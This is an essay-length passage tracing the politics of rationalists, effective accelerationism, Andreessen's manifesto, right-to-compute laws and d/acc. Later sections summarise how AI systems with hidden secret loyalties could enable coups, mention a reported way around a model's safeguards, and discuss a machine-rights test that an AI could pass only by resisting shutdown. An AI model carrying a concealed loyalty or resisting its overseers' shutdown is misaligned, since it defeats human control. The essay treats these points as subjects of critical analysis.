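By 2025 a great deal of safety research came from outside this network. *Whose Safety?* used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences by their titles and abstracts. Safety papers rose from 0.5 percent of papers in 2020 to 6.4 percent in 2025. Because the conferences also grew, the number of safety papers rose from about 35 a year to nearly 1,300. The count includes work on understanding and securing powerful models, which a researcher might do without having heard of Yudkowsky. LessWrong's 2024 survey reached only 41 people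 who work in AI, so it is a poor guide to the field.

The paper also found that 94 percent of the safety papers relied on automated measurements. Only 11 percent mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78 percent of AI ethics papers. The paper argues that this is a narrow idea of safety. The preference for measurement may come partly from the rationalists, but automated tests are standard throughout machine learning.

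### From libertarian to liberal

LessWrong readers have chosen political labels in surveys that began in 2009, shortly after the forum opened. The labels changed several times, so the table combines socialists with social democrats.

| Year | Respondents | Libertarian | Liberal | Socialist or social democrat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 166 | 45% | 38% | 12% |
| 2011 | 1,090 | 32% | 34% | 27% |
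| 2012 | 1,195 | 30% | 36% | 28% |
| 2014 | 1,503 | 25% | 28% | 39% |
| 2022 | 186 | 34% | 27% | 23% |
| 2023 | 558 | 25% | 32% | 29% |
| 2024 | 279 | 28% | 36% | 21% |

Libertarians were the largest group in 2009, but liberals and the left together outnumbered them. The libertarian share fell sharply by 2011 and has ranged between a quarter and a third since. In Hughes's 2002 poll, most Extropians were libertarians or anarchists, so the rationalists were less libertarian than the older movement almost from the beginning.

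These figures need a lot of care because people chose whether to answer, and turnout ranged from 61 in 2020 to 3,083 in 2016. Only 138 people gave a usable political answer in 2009. Even if they had been a random sample, the libertarian share could easily have been anywhere from 37 to 53 percent. The fall since 2009 is too large to be chance alone, but the difference between 2011 and 2024 could be. The 2011 survey also explained its labels, and one left-wing libertarian commented that the explanation had led him to choose "socialism" instead of "libertarianism".

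The early fall most likely happened because new readers arrived. The member who analysed the 2011 answers found that libertarians were more common among the longest-standing members, many of whom had come from Overcoming Bias, where economics and markets were regular subjects. Readers from the Overcoming Bias period made up 28 percent of respondents in 2011 and only 8 percent in 2024. The same member also suggested that more foreigners had joined and that they were more often socialists. This looks doubtful, because Screwtape (2024), in *2023 Survey Results*, found more social democrats and fewer libertarians when looking at Americans alone.

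Effective altruists are further to the left. In the 2019 survey of the movement by the research group Rethink Priorities, 72 percent placed themselves on the left or centre-left. In the 2022 survey, which more than 3,500 people answered, about 77 percent did so, and 3 percent placed themselves on the right. These respondents also chose whether to take part, but the gap between left and right is so wide that the movement is very unlikely to be mainly libertarian.

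Some members think the rationalists have recently moved a little to the right, citing pronatalism and growing distrust of government. The surveys only slightly support this. Conservatives were 3 percent of respondents in 2011, 2 percent in 2023 and 5 percent (13 people) in 2024. Neoreactionaries, who reject democracy and whom several rationalist blogs debated at length, made up 1.9 percent of respondents in *2014 Survey Results*.

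The rationalists' political ideas changed less than their labels. In the same 2014 survey, 41 people chose "futarchist" from a more detailed list. Futarchy is Hanson's plan for voters to choose a country's goals and betting markets to determine its policies, so his idea futures had found supporters well beyond the Extropians. On that list, 192 people chose "left-libertarian" and 164 chose plain "libertarian".

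The average respondent in 2022 favoured fairly open immigration and a basic income but wanted slightly lower taxes. In 2023 members rated the claim that the government knows well how to balance costs and benefits, and the average was 2 on a scale where 5 meant full agreement. Although liberals outnumbered libertarians in the group, it was nearly as suspicious of officials as Max More would have liked.

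The arrival of new members also doesn't explain why leading rationalists turned to the state for help with AI. Most of the fall in the libertarian share had happened by 2011, but Yudkowsky did not publicly call for governments to shut down advanced AI development until 2023. In the 2011 analysis, members who had read more of his essays and were more active on the forum were more afraid of AI, but no more libertarian than other members. This suggests that readers mainly adopted LessWrong's view of the danger and kept their existing politics.

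## Where accelerationism came from

In May 2022 an anonymous Twitter account, Beff Jezos, announced "effective accelerationism" (e/acc), a play on "effective altruism". The New Atlantis reports that several users asked in reply what e/acc was, while the political scientist Samo Burja complained that accelerationism had become "just a buzzword".

Guillaume Verdon, who ran the account, has a doctorate in quantum machine learning and had worked on quantum computing at Google, according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*. Forbes revealed his identity in December 2023. In his reply, quoted in the forum post *E/acc and the political compass of AI war*, Verdon said he had founded his company, Extropic, at about the same time as e/acc, and that his ideas about computing had "definitely influenced" the first e/acc writings.

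His own physics is therefore one source of e/acc. Nick Land and the Extropians are other possible sources. Investors who wanted light regulation had a reason to promote the movement.

### From thermodynamics to "build faster"

Verdon and a co-author who writes as bayeslord published *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* on 10 July 2022. The main steps of their argument are:

1. Matter with a supply of energy tends to rearrange itself so that it captures and uses up more energy. The physicist Jeremy England calls this dissipative adaptation.
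2. The universe therefore favours life, because living things capture energy well and make copies of themselves that do the same.
3. Intelligence helps living things find more energy, so the universe favours intelligence too.
4. Companies and states compete for resources much as organisms do. Capitalism moves resources to the useful ones, which makes it a form of intelligence.
5. No central authority can understand this system well enough to steer it, whereas free competition tries many things and keeps what works.
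6. Heavy regulation reduces the variety of things people try, so it slows the growth of civilisation.
7. People should therefore follow the "will of the universe" and speed up technology.

"Energy" here means free energy, the part that can do useful work. When a car burns petrol, all the energy still exists as heat in the surrounding air, but it can no longer move the car. Entropy is roughly a measure of how far energy has spread out. Verdon judges progress by the Kardashev scale, which Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* explains. A type 1 civilisation uses all the energy available on its planet, a type 2 all the energy of its star, and a type 3 all the energy of its galaxy.

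The first step claims more than the physics supports. The *Notes* derive it from a theorem that compares a process with the same process run backwards. If σ is the entropy the process produces, in suitable units, then:

probability of the process ÷ probability of its exact reverse = e^σ

With σ = 5, the process is about 148 times as likely as its reverse. This helps explain why eggs break but don't reassemble themselves. It doesn't determine which of two different processes will happen. England does compare different outcomes, but which one happens also depends on how easily matter can reach each of them. A log in a shed would release a lot of energy if it burned, but it can lie there for decades if nobody lights it.

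*The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* calls this supposed principle the core of e/acc and notes how easily the idea has spread. Truthdig objects that Verdon writes as if England's theory were established when it is speculative, and that England doesn't apply it to companies.

Energy use is also a strange measure of success. The Sun gives off nearly twenty trillion times as much power as humanity uses, yet it has no intelligence. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* partly avoids this problem by referring to turning energy into "utility", but physics can't determine what is useful or to whom.

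The fifth step rests partly on a theorem by the biologist R. A. Fisher, which implies that a population's average fitness rises faster when fitness varies more. If half of an industry grows by 2 percent a year and the other half by 10 percent, average growth is 6 percent in the first year. By the second year the faster half makes up more of the industry, so the average rises to about 6.15 percent. If every company grew by 6 percent a year, the average would stay at 6 percent.

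But selection favours whatever grows. If companies grow faster because they save money by dumping waste in a river, the industry will get better at dumping waste. Variety also helps only if the other experiments survive when one fails, and Bostrom worried that they might not survive a failure with AI.

The rest of the fifth step is close to More's defence of spontaneous order. Verdon and bayeslord add that even total surveillance wouldn't make central planning work, because officials would still have to use models simple enough for people to understand. They also warn that if the people at the top are corrupt or wrong, the damage spreads to everyone below them.

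The seventh step would not follow even if the first six were true because, as Truthdig points out, Verdon moves from what is the case to what ought to be. A reader who commented on the *Notes* imagined a doctor who could treat a woman's cancer but refuses, on the grounds that the universe wills her nutrients to return to the soil. The doctor may be right about what happens to the nutrients, but that gives her no reason to go without treatment.

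Verdon could reply that resistance is pointless, because groups that slow down will lose to groups that don't. This avoids the fallacy, but it turns his argument into a prediction about competition, like Vinge's, to which thermodynamics adds very little. The reply also makes e/acc less necessary, since a process that nobody can stop shouldn't need a movement to support it.

A better way to fix the argument is to add a moral premise, that a universe with more intelligence and consciousness is a better one. Verdon seems to believe this, but many people who fear AI believe it too, and on Bostrom's figures the premise justifies hurrying only if hurrying adds very little danger. Truthdig quotes Verdon as putting the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI at "zero or near zero", and his case for speed depends much more on this estimate than on thermodynamics.

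The *Notes* offer little support for the estimate. They argue that intelligent machines without consciousness would lose out to conscious ones, but they don't explain why consciousness would help a machine capture energy. They also expect higher forms of intelligence to win in the long run, but that could happen even if the winners killed everyone.

### What e/acc took from Nick Land

Land taught philosophy at the University of Warwick in the 1990s, where he was a leading member of a group called the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit. He saw capital and machine intelligence as a single process that drives itself. In his view, competition makes companies buy better machines, better machines make the competition faster, and in time human beings become an obstacle. Philosophy for Life's *Accelerationism, amphetamine philosophy, and the Death Trip* quotes him as saying he has no interest in human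 liberation, only in "liberation of the means of production". The essay describes the group's worship of technology as similar to Californian transhumanism, but much darker.

The critic Benjamin Noys gave accelerationism its name. In *The Corpse of Accelerationism*, Noys (2025) defines it as a cultural movement that embraced technology to break through to a future after capitalism. He thinks the left-wing version has faded, while Land's right-wing version persists. Violent racists also call themselves accelerationists, meaning that they want to speed up social conflict, but this use of the word has little to do with Silicon Valley.

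There is good evidence that e/acc borrowed from Land. Verdon and bayeslord credit him in a footnote with the idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence. They also write that the process they want to speed up is heading for a "technocapital singularity". Land used this phrase in the first line of his 1990s essay "Meltdown", and it is too odd for two people to have coined separately. Verdon may still know Land's work only slightly, since phrases like this circulate on Twitter among people who have never read the essays.

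Noys adds that e/acc borrows from science fiction. In his novels, William Gibson had already imagined vast corporations that behave like living things, though he meant this as a nightmare.

According to Ecstatic Integration, Land later had a breakdown, moved to China and took up the neoreactionary ideas of Curtis Yarvin, an American programmer who wants to replace democracy with government by something like a chief executive. Land's 2012 essays, "The Dark Enlightenment", brought neoreaction to a wider audience.

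Neoreactionaries and rationalists knew each other's work. Yarvin debated futarchy with Robin Hanson in 2010, and Scott Alexander published a long rebuttal of neoreaction in 2013. A former media director of Yudkowsky's institute helped start a neoreactionary blog called More Right, an obvious reply to LessWrong. In October 2013 Land wrote "Against Orthogonality", a post attacking the view, common on LessWrong, that a mind of any intelligence could have almost any goal. He thought that a mind able to improve itself would come to want intelligence above everything else.

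These exchanges were mostly arguments between opponents, and they don't show that e/acc came from neoreaction. Turing Church notes that the text by Land cited in the *Notes* is in a collection of his writings from 1987 to 2007, so Verdon and bayeslord were citing work from before his neoreactionary period.

### Extropian words and Extropian people

Verdon's vocabulary sounds Extropian, but he and the Extropians used it differently. The Observer described the Extropians in 1995 as "devoted to fighting entropy", whereas the *Notes* present life as good because it produces entropy faster. Both can be right about the physics, since living things keep themselves in order by increasing the disorder around them, just as a refrigerator keeps its contents cold by heating the kitchen. But Verdon starts from the entropy that life produces rather than the order the Extropians cared about, so he probably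 did not learn his physics from More.

The name Extropic is weak evidence of descent from More's extropianism. The company designs computers around the thermodynamics of systems far from equilibrium, so a pun on "entropy" would suit it even if Verdon had never read More.

Perry Metzger is a more direct link. More recalled in 2001 that Metzger had once been "an incredibly prolific poster" on the Extropians list but later gave it up completely and went on to make plenty of money. He kept his politics, though, and CryptoCoinsNews calls him an "uncompromising Extropian Libertarian" and quotes him describing himself as a "Transhumanist Market Anarchist". He and Verdon both sit on the board of the Alliance for the Future.

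But the Alliance began in 2024, when e/acc was already well known. Metzger's role shows that an old Extropian chose to ally with e/acc. Showing that he helped shape the movement would require evidence that Verdon knew him or read him before the summer of 2022.

Other old Extropians liked e/acc, with reservations. Max More wrote an essay about it in 2024, and his own summary is still on the Lifeboat Foundation's website. He says e/acc has "unacknowledged roots" in Extropian transhumanism and in writers on the Singularity. He criticises its instruction to follow the will of the universe and thinks the *Notes* are wrong about how e/acc differs from transhumanism. Yet he concludes that e/acc is "more right than wrong", and he proposes his own version, "long/acc", which would speed up research on extending life.

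More is right to reject the supposed contrast, because many transhumanists have no special loyalty to biological life either. Truthdig, which is hostile to both movements, makes the same objection. More's claim about roots is harder to accept on his word alone. As the founder of the older movement, he has an interest in being seen as the ancestor of the newer one, and influence that nobody acknowledged is hard to distinguish from coincidence.

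Giulio Prisco wrote in December 2023 that he had looked for reasons not to call himself an e/acc and found none. He agreed that people should align themselves with the will of the universe, though he joked that his temperament was closer to "slow/acc". A reader replied that e/acc sounded too utilitarian for anyone who cares mainly about virtue.

More and Prisco have since come to disagree about how fast AI will change things. In *A conversation with Max More*, Prisco reports that recent AI has made him much more optimistic, while More has become more cautious. More doubted that large language models would lead to superintelligence or cure ageing soon, and he expected regulation and culture to slow the adoption of new technology. The archive of More's *Extropic Thoughts* includes a 2025 essay called "Putting Brakes on the Singularity".

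### Andreessen's manifesto

The best-known accelerationist text is *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) by Marc Andreessen, who co-founded the browser company Netscape and later the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. He argues that everything good depends on growth, and that technology is the only source of growth that never runs out. Instead of notes, he lists 56 "patron saints" whose work he recommends, including John Galt, a character in a novel by Ayn Rand.

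| Tradition | Names on Andreessen's list |
|---|---|
| e/acc | Beff Jezos, bayeslord |
| Warwick accelerationism | Nick Land |
| Whole Earth network and *Wired* | Stewart Brand, Kevin Kelly, Louis Rossetto |
| Thinkers the Whole Earth network admired | Buckminster Fuller, Douglas Engelbart |
| Free-market economics | Friedrich Hayek, Ludwig von Mises, Milton Friedman, David Friedman |
| The Singularity | Ray Kurzweil |
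| Italian Futurism | Filippo Tommaso Marinetti |

Andreessen's list leaves out More, Bell, Vinge, Drexler and Hanson. He may have read them anyway, but the list is better evidence of his interest in Brand's circle than in the Extropians. It does include David Friedman and Hayek, who were also on More's reading list, but an investor who likes free markets could easily have found them without More.

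Andreessen writes that his enemies are bad ideas, not bad people. He describes a sixty-year "demoralization campaign" against technology and lists names for it, starting with "existential risk" and including "sustainability", "tech ethics", "trust and safety", "the limits of growth" and the precautionary principle. Brand is therefore an awkward choice of saint, given his magazines' interest in ecology. But Brand later came to support nuclear power, as Andreessen does, so Andreessen may have had the older Brand in mind.

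His history of the precautionary principle is doubtful. He says people invented it to stop nuclear power, but historians usually trace it to West German clean-air policy in the 1970s.

He borrows Hayek's argument against central planning, as More did, and it is just as weak an argument against testing a dangerous product.

Andreessen takes from Land the idea of a "techno-capital machine", in which markets and inventions keep driving each other on. Land thought human purposes were irrelevant to this process, but Andreessen says it may be "the most pro-human thing there is" and that all the machines work for us.

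Andreessen thinks people will keep their place in the economy mainly because of the theory of comparative advantage, which holds that even someone who is better than everyone else at everything gains by specialising and buying the rest. People would therefore always have something to sell, and he adds that human wants are endless. But the theory doesn't guarantee a living wage. If a machine can do a day's work for $5, few employers will pay a person much more than that for the same work.

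Andreessen also believes that slowing AI causes preventable deaths, which he calls "a form of murder". Like Max More when discussing the FDA, he leaves out the deaths that caution prevents.

Andreessen's manifesto contains hardly any of Verdon's physics. Andreessen does recommend putting intelligence and energy into a feedback loop, but his reason is that abundance would be good for people. This makes his argument easier to defend than Verdon's, which has to derive a duty from thermodynamics.

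Andreessen's manifesto takes some of its tone from Marinetti, who published the founding manifesto of Italian Futurism in 1909. Andreessen adapts Marinetti's call for poetry to be a violent attack on unknown forces, replacing poetry with technology. Prisco calls himself a follower of the Italian Futurists, and Noys had been comparing accelerationism with their movement for years.

Andreessen denies that techno-optimism is a political philosophy. Meyer (2023) disagrees, with good reason, in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*. In the manifesto, Andreessen names socialism and "statism" as enemies and says that a universal basic income would turn people into "zoo animals". But he sees no conflict between profits and a welfare system, and he wants the United States to have a strong army, so he is not an anarchist and has little in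 common with Extropians like Bell.

### The investors' interest

Venture capitalists make money when young companies grow quickly, and regulation is especially expensive for young companies. If obeying a new law costs $2 million a year, that is a fifth of a start-up's $10 million budget but a tiny share of Google's. Andreessen Horowitz would therefore have reason to oppose many AI laws even if e/acc had never existed.

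The firm has acted on this interest by supporting a proposal in Congress to stop American states from passing their own AI laws for ten years, which failed in the Senate (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI also supported the proposal, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, had earlier asked governments to regulate the most advanced AI. A company can want fewer rules without sharing the accelerationist belief in the will of the universe.

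Investors seem to have spread e/acc rather than invented it, since the *Notes* appeared fifteen months before Andreessen's manifesto, which names Verdon as an influence. Verdon needed investors for his own company, so he stood to gain from their approval, but appealing to thermodynamics was an unusual way to seek it.

The firm's interest does not explain everything in the manifesto either. Citation Needed charges that e/acc is only a cover for the industry's usual aims. That fits the demand for fewer rules quite well, but it fits less well with the long quotation from Nietzsche, which is unlikely to have helped persuade lawmakers. Andreessen probably believes most of what he wrote and also expects to profit from it.

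The investor Joe Lonsdale, whom Turner used as an example of the Texan Ideology, has also promoted Verdon. Lonsdale's introduction to an interview with Verdon calls e/acc a "cultural counterforce" to people who spread distrust of technology, and blames gloomy science fiction for part of that distrust.

### e/acc in 2026

RealClearBooks' *Superhuman Fantasies* (2026) reports that e/acc has gained ground among Silicon Valley technologists and the new right, and describes its policy as deregulating the technology industry, especially AI, nuclear power and nanotechnology. There are no membership figures or surveys like LessWrong's, so it is hard to tell how many people still call themselves e/acc.

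By then Andreessen's version seems to have become better known than Verdon's. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues argue in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) that AI would be safer in an economy that did not aim at endless growth. They think accelerationism is influencing how companies develop AI. Their summary of effective accelerationism closely follows Andreessen's manifesto, including the claims that human wants are infinite and that everything good comes from growth, and leaves out dissipative adaptation. They worry most about the movement's "blind faith in markets", which they think leaves no room for new social institutions to go with the new technology.

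The people around e/acc have mostly turned to business and ordinary politics. Verdon runs Extropic. In a 2024 interview with Reason, *Guillaume Verdon*, he discussed decentralised AI and whether there should be a "Second Amendment for AI", by analogy with the constitutional right to own guns. Brian Chau wrote against a California AI bill for Reason while he was executive director of the Alliance for the Future, a job he has since left.

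Horowitz and Andreessen (2023) recorded a conversation about Andreessen's manifesto, and their firm republished the recording on 1 January 2026. Andreessen Horowitz and Lonsdale are among the backers of Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict AI regulation and started with $100 million, according to SiliconANGLE's *Silicon Valley AI leaders launch $100M Leading the Future super-PAC* (2025).

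## What autonomy means to the two camps today

A "Second Amendment for AI", the idea Verdon discussed with Reason, would presumably protect people who want to own and use AI. But "autonomy" has four different meanings in arguments about AI, and a policy that increases one kind often reduces another:

- A person is free to use AI if she can run the model she likes for any lawful purpose without asking permission.
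- A developer is free to build if he can train and release models without a licence.
- A society is free from concentrated power if no company, official or machine can use AI to rule everyone else.
- A machine is autonomous if it can carry out long tasks without people supervising it. This is an ability and not a right, since a self-driving car has it without having any rights.

Accelerationists mostly prize the freedom to use and build AI. Barkley and Chinault of the Abundance Institute likewise write that innovators should not need a "permission slip" from the government. The safety movement mostly fears autonomous machines, a fear reflected in the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. People in both camps object to concentrated power but disagree about who is likely to seize it.

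Neither camp is unanimous. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) warns against sorting everyone into two groups. The paper is about AI ethics and AI safety, but some of its examples apply here too, including how much control individuals should have over AI and whether AI companies' power is antidemocratic.

### Published weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. When a company publishes them, anyone with suitable hardware can run and change the model, and the company can't take the weights back. Users gain most clearly, because they can keep their data on their own machines and nobody can weaken the model without telling them. Other developers gain a model that might have cost them millions to train. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) adds that people outside the West can cheaply adapt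 open models to local needs.

Someone without much money gains less. The largest models need servers that few individuals can afford, so most people would still rent them from a company. But several companies could offer the same model, which makes it harder for any one of them to dictate terms.

Whether society gains from publishing a model depends on what the model can do. A published model that writes essays spreads power widely, but one that can break into hospital computers also gives power to criminals, at the expense of patients who may never have chosen to use AI. If somebody sets up a copy as an agent on a private server, the company that built the model can't switch it off, though publication alone doesn't make the model independent.

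Open weights resemble the Whole Earth ideal of self-reliance with tools, but a link between the two is only plausible. A more likely source is programmers' tradition of free software, which existed long before anyone published an AI model.

### What "right to compute" laws protect

Montana passed the first "right to compute" law in April 2025. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) requires any government restriction on the lawful private use of computing to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling public interest. The act covers hardware, software, cryptography and machine learning. A county that wanted to ban powerful home servers because a few people might misuse them would have to show that a milder rule, such as punishing the misuse, would not work.

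The protection has large gaps. It restrains only state and local government, so it wouldn't help a Montanan whom an AI company refuses to serve, and it doesn't override federal law. The legislature also passed it as an ordinary law, so later legislators can repeal it or make exceptions. The act already lists several interests that count as compelling, including stopping fraud, harmful deepfakes and nuisances from data centres.

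Barkley and Chinault illustrate an infringement by imagining a family that needs special approval for its home server. They compare this with a real proposal, a California bill for models that cost over $100 million to train. They acknowledge that its sponsors meant to cover only the largest developers, but fear that it would have made lower thresholds easier to introduce. So far, the dispute has mainly concerned the developer's freedom. Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US, as Electricity Bills Skyrocket* reports critics' warning that right-to-compute laws could mostly benefit large corporations. That seems right for now, although a small business would also benefit if a city or state agency tried to restrict ordinary software.

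The act does little to limit autonomous machines. Anyone who uses AI to control critical infrastructure must write a risk management policy, but only after deploying the system. Legislators dropped a call for "shutdown capabilities" from the bill's title.

Other states have been slower. New Hampshire's House passed a similar bill in March 2026, but the Senate sent it for further study in May (New Hampshire General Court, *relative to the right to compute*, 2026). A constitutional amendment would have given individuals firmer protection, but the House killed it in January (LegiScan, *NH CACR6*, 2026).

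The documented origins of these laws are in free-market policy groups and cryptocurrency. Pluribus News reports that Montana's bill came from the Frontier Institute, a think tank whose board includes the bill's sponsor, and that it built on a 2023 "right to mine" law for digital currency. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which writes model laws for states, offers nearly identical text in its *Right to Compute Act*. In the R Street Institute's *‘Right-to-Compute’ Laws May Be Coming to Your State This Year*, the policy analyst Adam Thierer says he has argued for a "freedom to innovate" for 34 years.

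That would take Thierer back to the early 1990s, when Max More hoped for a constitutional right to modify oneself. Extropians may plausibly have influenced the laws, but Thierer and More could also have started from the same libertarian ideas. Extropians did contribute to the ideas behind cryptocurrency, but this connects them to the technology that Montana first protected, not to the legal argument.

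In the critical essay *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations*, Thomas argues that e/acc's supporters deny the danger from AI because they are repelled by government intervention. This may be true of some, but Thomas infers their motives from their manifestos, and someone who honestly thinks the risk is close to zero would oppose regulation too.

### Holding back the strongest models

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in software. It initially gave access only to a fixed group of companies, so that they could repair their own systems first. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) reports that on 9 June the company released Fable 5 to everyone and Mythos 5 to vetted partners. Fable was Mythos with extra safeguards, which passed risky requests to an older model.

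Fable normally notified users when this happened. But Goldman (2026) reported that Anthropic had also secretly limited the use of Fable for AI research, and that it quickly reversed this policy after researchers protested. The Stimson Center describes the hidden limit more narrowly, as a safeguard against people training smaller models on Fable's answers.

On 12 June, Amazon told the White House about a way around Fable's safeguards. The government then barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic withdrew both for everyone because the rule was too complicated to follow. Anthropic has since released newer versions.

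Anthropic protected many people who had never heard of Mythos by holding it back while companies fixed their software. The covert limit is much harder to defend as protection, partly because Anthropic competes with some of the people it was hindering. It was also using its freedom as a developer to reduce the freedom of researchers, who can't complain or choose another model when they don't know why they got a poor answer.

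A company's claim to be protecting the public is stronger if its restrictions are visible and end once defenders have had time to prepare. The Stimson Center accepts that a temporary limit may have been right for Mythos, but thinks long-term limits would leave too much power with a few companies and officials. It cites an estimate that open models are only six to nine months behind the best closed ones, so a restriction can't keep a capability away from attackers for long. Six months is still enough time to repair a lot of software if somebody pays for the work, but the government was proposing to cut $700 million from its main civilian cybersecurity agency.

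Giving the decision to the government doesn't necessarily spread power either. On 12 June officials caused users around the world to lose access to two models at once, without having to persuade anyone outside the government.

### Seizing power with AI

Some safety researchers worry that people will use obedient AI to take over a country. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) points out that even dictators depend on soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse orders. A general who sends 10,000 soldiers against parliament must worry that many will go home, but if he sends 10,000 robots, he only has to worry about who controls their software.

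They describe three ways this could happen. A head of state could openly replace officials with AI systems that are loyal to him. Someone at an AI company could hide a secret loyalty in systems that the army later buys. Or a few senior people could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it for hacking, persuasion, strategy and weapons design until they were strong enough to stage a coup.

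Libertarians share much of this worry, since an army that never refuses an order would remove one of the last limits on the state. They would probably also like the proposals to share the most advanced systems among several stakeholders and to have governments buy critical AI from several independent suppliers. They may be less happy with the call for more government oversight of AI projects, though nobody can discover a secret loyalty in a company's models unless outsiders can inspect them.

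Several stakeholders can share an AI system without its weights being published. A legislature and a court could have access to the same AI as the president without every criminal having it too. This could limit both coups and misuse, although someone must still choose who gets access.

The worry about coups also makes some safety proposals look more dangerous. If a treaty left advanced AI in the hands of two or three governments, their leaders would have the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues fear. A treaty that stopped everyone from building such systems would avoid this, but only if governments obeyed it too.

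A link between this concern and the Extropians is plausible at most. Max More distrusted central power in much the same way, but people have feared rulers with private armies for centuries.

### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has tried to answer both camps with defensive acceleration, or d/acc. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) argues that people should speed up technologies that make defence easier relative to attack and that work without giving more power to a central authority. He thinks these aims support each other, because when attack is easy, people tend to end up under the rule of whoever is strongest.

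His main example is an imaginary pandemic in 2042. A day after scientists identify the virus, people can download an update that lets their pocket air testers recognise it. Good ventilation is already slowing the spread, and any modern hospital will soon be able to make a vaccine from open instructions. About 60 percent of people put on a mask when their tester beeps and stay at home if they are infected. Nobody orders a lockdown, and the outbreak is over in two months.

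Suppose better air has cut the number of people each patient infects from 3 to 1.5. If masks and staying at home prevent 40 percent of the remaining infections, the number falls to 0.9 and the outbreak shrinks.

Defence can also reduce risk more than restricting access does. In a hypothetical example, ten groups try to start a pandemic, each with a 10 percent chance of success, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 65 percent. Keeping the technology from half of them lowers that chance to 41 percent, while defences that cut each group's chance to 1 percent lower it to just under 10 percent. Some weapons, however, may have no good defence.

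Buterin explains d/acc by removing one part at a time. Without the preference for defence, it becomes a decentralised e/acc. Without decentralisation, it becomes safety through central control, as in a Bostrom scenario he quotes where everyone wears a surveillance device called a "freedom tag". Without acceleration, it becomes an attempt to slow progress, which he thinks can't work forever because whoever cheats will get ahead.

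The criticism he found most convincing came from AI safety researchers, who told him that superintelligence might arrive before anyone finished building the defences. His first answer is to make people who use AI liable for the damage it causes, and to extend that liability to companies that supply or develop it. If that isn't enough, he wants the ability to cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies approved them every week. The approval would cover every chip or none, so an army couldn't get an exemption.

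Buterin calls these measures temporary because he expects that in five years a laptop will be able to do what now takes a supercomputer. The chip plan also fits badly with his second criterion, since it relies on central bodies. Their power would be unusually narrow, though, because they could only stop everyone at once, with no way to single out a user.

Buterin's ideas have won support close to the safety movement. Matt Clifford, who helped lead the first AI Safety Summit, called defensive acceleration "one of the most important ideas in the world today", according to 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist careers organisation. Clifford's start-up incubator launched a programme for companies working on it.

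But d/acc has not reconciled the camps. a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026) presents a recorded debate in which Buterin and Verdon discussed whether anyone can or should steer AI's progress. The notes to a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* still contrast e/acc's wish to go as fast as possible with Buterin's concern about losing control. Buterin's criteria are also hard to apply to a model like Mythos, because a program's owner and a thief can use the same skill to find its flaws. Whether the model helps defence depends largely on who gets it first, so somebody has to decide who that will be.

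The link between d/acc and the Whole Earth network is documented. Buterin names Brand's "access to tools" and Buckminster Fuller's hope for wide participation as part of the tradition that d/acc continues. He also names John Stuart Mill, so Brand was not necessarily his source. The connection with the Extropians is weaker. Devcon's *d/acc closing panel* (2024) lists Buterin and Robin Hanson as speakers, but it took place about a year after Buterin first proposed d/acc. The "differential" in d/acc probably comes from Bostrom's differential development.

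### Freedom for machines

Buterin wants AI to extend what people can do, like a powered suit that responds to its wearer. In February 2026 he criticised a developer's autonomous agent for "lengthening the feedback distance" between people and AI, according to ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates*. Someone who checks an agent's work every ten minutes can catch a mistake before it does much harm, but if she checks only once a month, the agent may repeat the mistake thousands of times before she sees it. Companies still have a strong reason to check less often, because checking takes up expensive working time.

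Some transhumanists would go further and give machines rights. Thomas quotes the sociologist Steve Fuller, who imagines a "Republic of Humanity" open to humans, animals and machines. To Fuller, a being deserves rights if it has a "capacity for self-assertion against a countervailing force".

Fuller's rule is a dangerous test for AI because a system could pass only by resisting its owners' attempts to switch it off, which is the behaviour safety researchers most want to prevent. The rule would also seem to exclude newborn babies, and Thomas objects that it leaves the weak with no claim to exist.

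A better reason for giving an AI rights would be that it can suffer or has wishes. Nobody knows whether present systems do either. Even if they did, it could be wrong to mistreat them but acceptable to supervise them, just as parents must not harm a child but may stop her from running into the road. Political rights would raise a further problem, because software is easy to copy. If every copy of an AI had a vote, whoever could afford the most servers would win the election.

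Fuller drew on earlier transhumanists. He and Veronika Lipinska named their book *The Proactionary Imperative* after More's proactionary principle, and Thomas shows that they built on FM-2030's "UpWing" politics. The source of Fuller's idea of freedom for machines is less clear. Yudkowsky had defended something similar in 1999, when he compared controlling an AI to giving a child a "loyalty implant", but Fuller may not have read him.

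## What regulation means to the two camps, from the 1990s to 2026

In the 1990s, people around *Wired*, the WELL and the Extropians list mostly agreed that governments should leave new technology alone. Accelerationists still hold that view. Some of the best-known people in the AI safety movement once shared it but now want governments to control AI more strictly than almost any other technology.

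### Two complaints from the 1990s

On 8 February 1996 President Clinton signed a Telecommunications Act that banned "indecent" material on the internet. In *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace*, Barlow (1996) told the world's governments that they had no sovereignty there, and in his covering email he complained of a $250,000 penalty for swearing online. John Perry Barlow was a lyricist for the Grateful Dead and a co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for civil liberties online. He was also a member of the WELL, and his email quoted his "good friend" Louis Rossetto of *Wired*, so the declaration came directly out of the circle around Stewart Brand.

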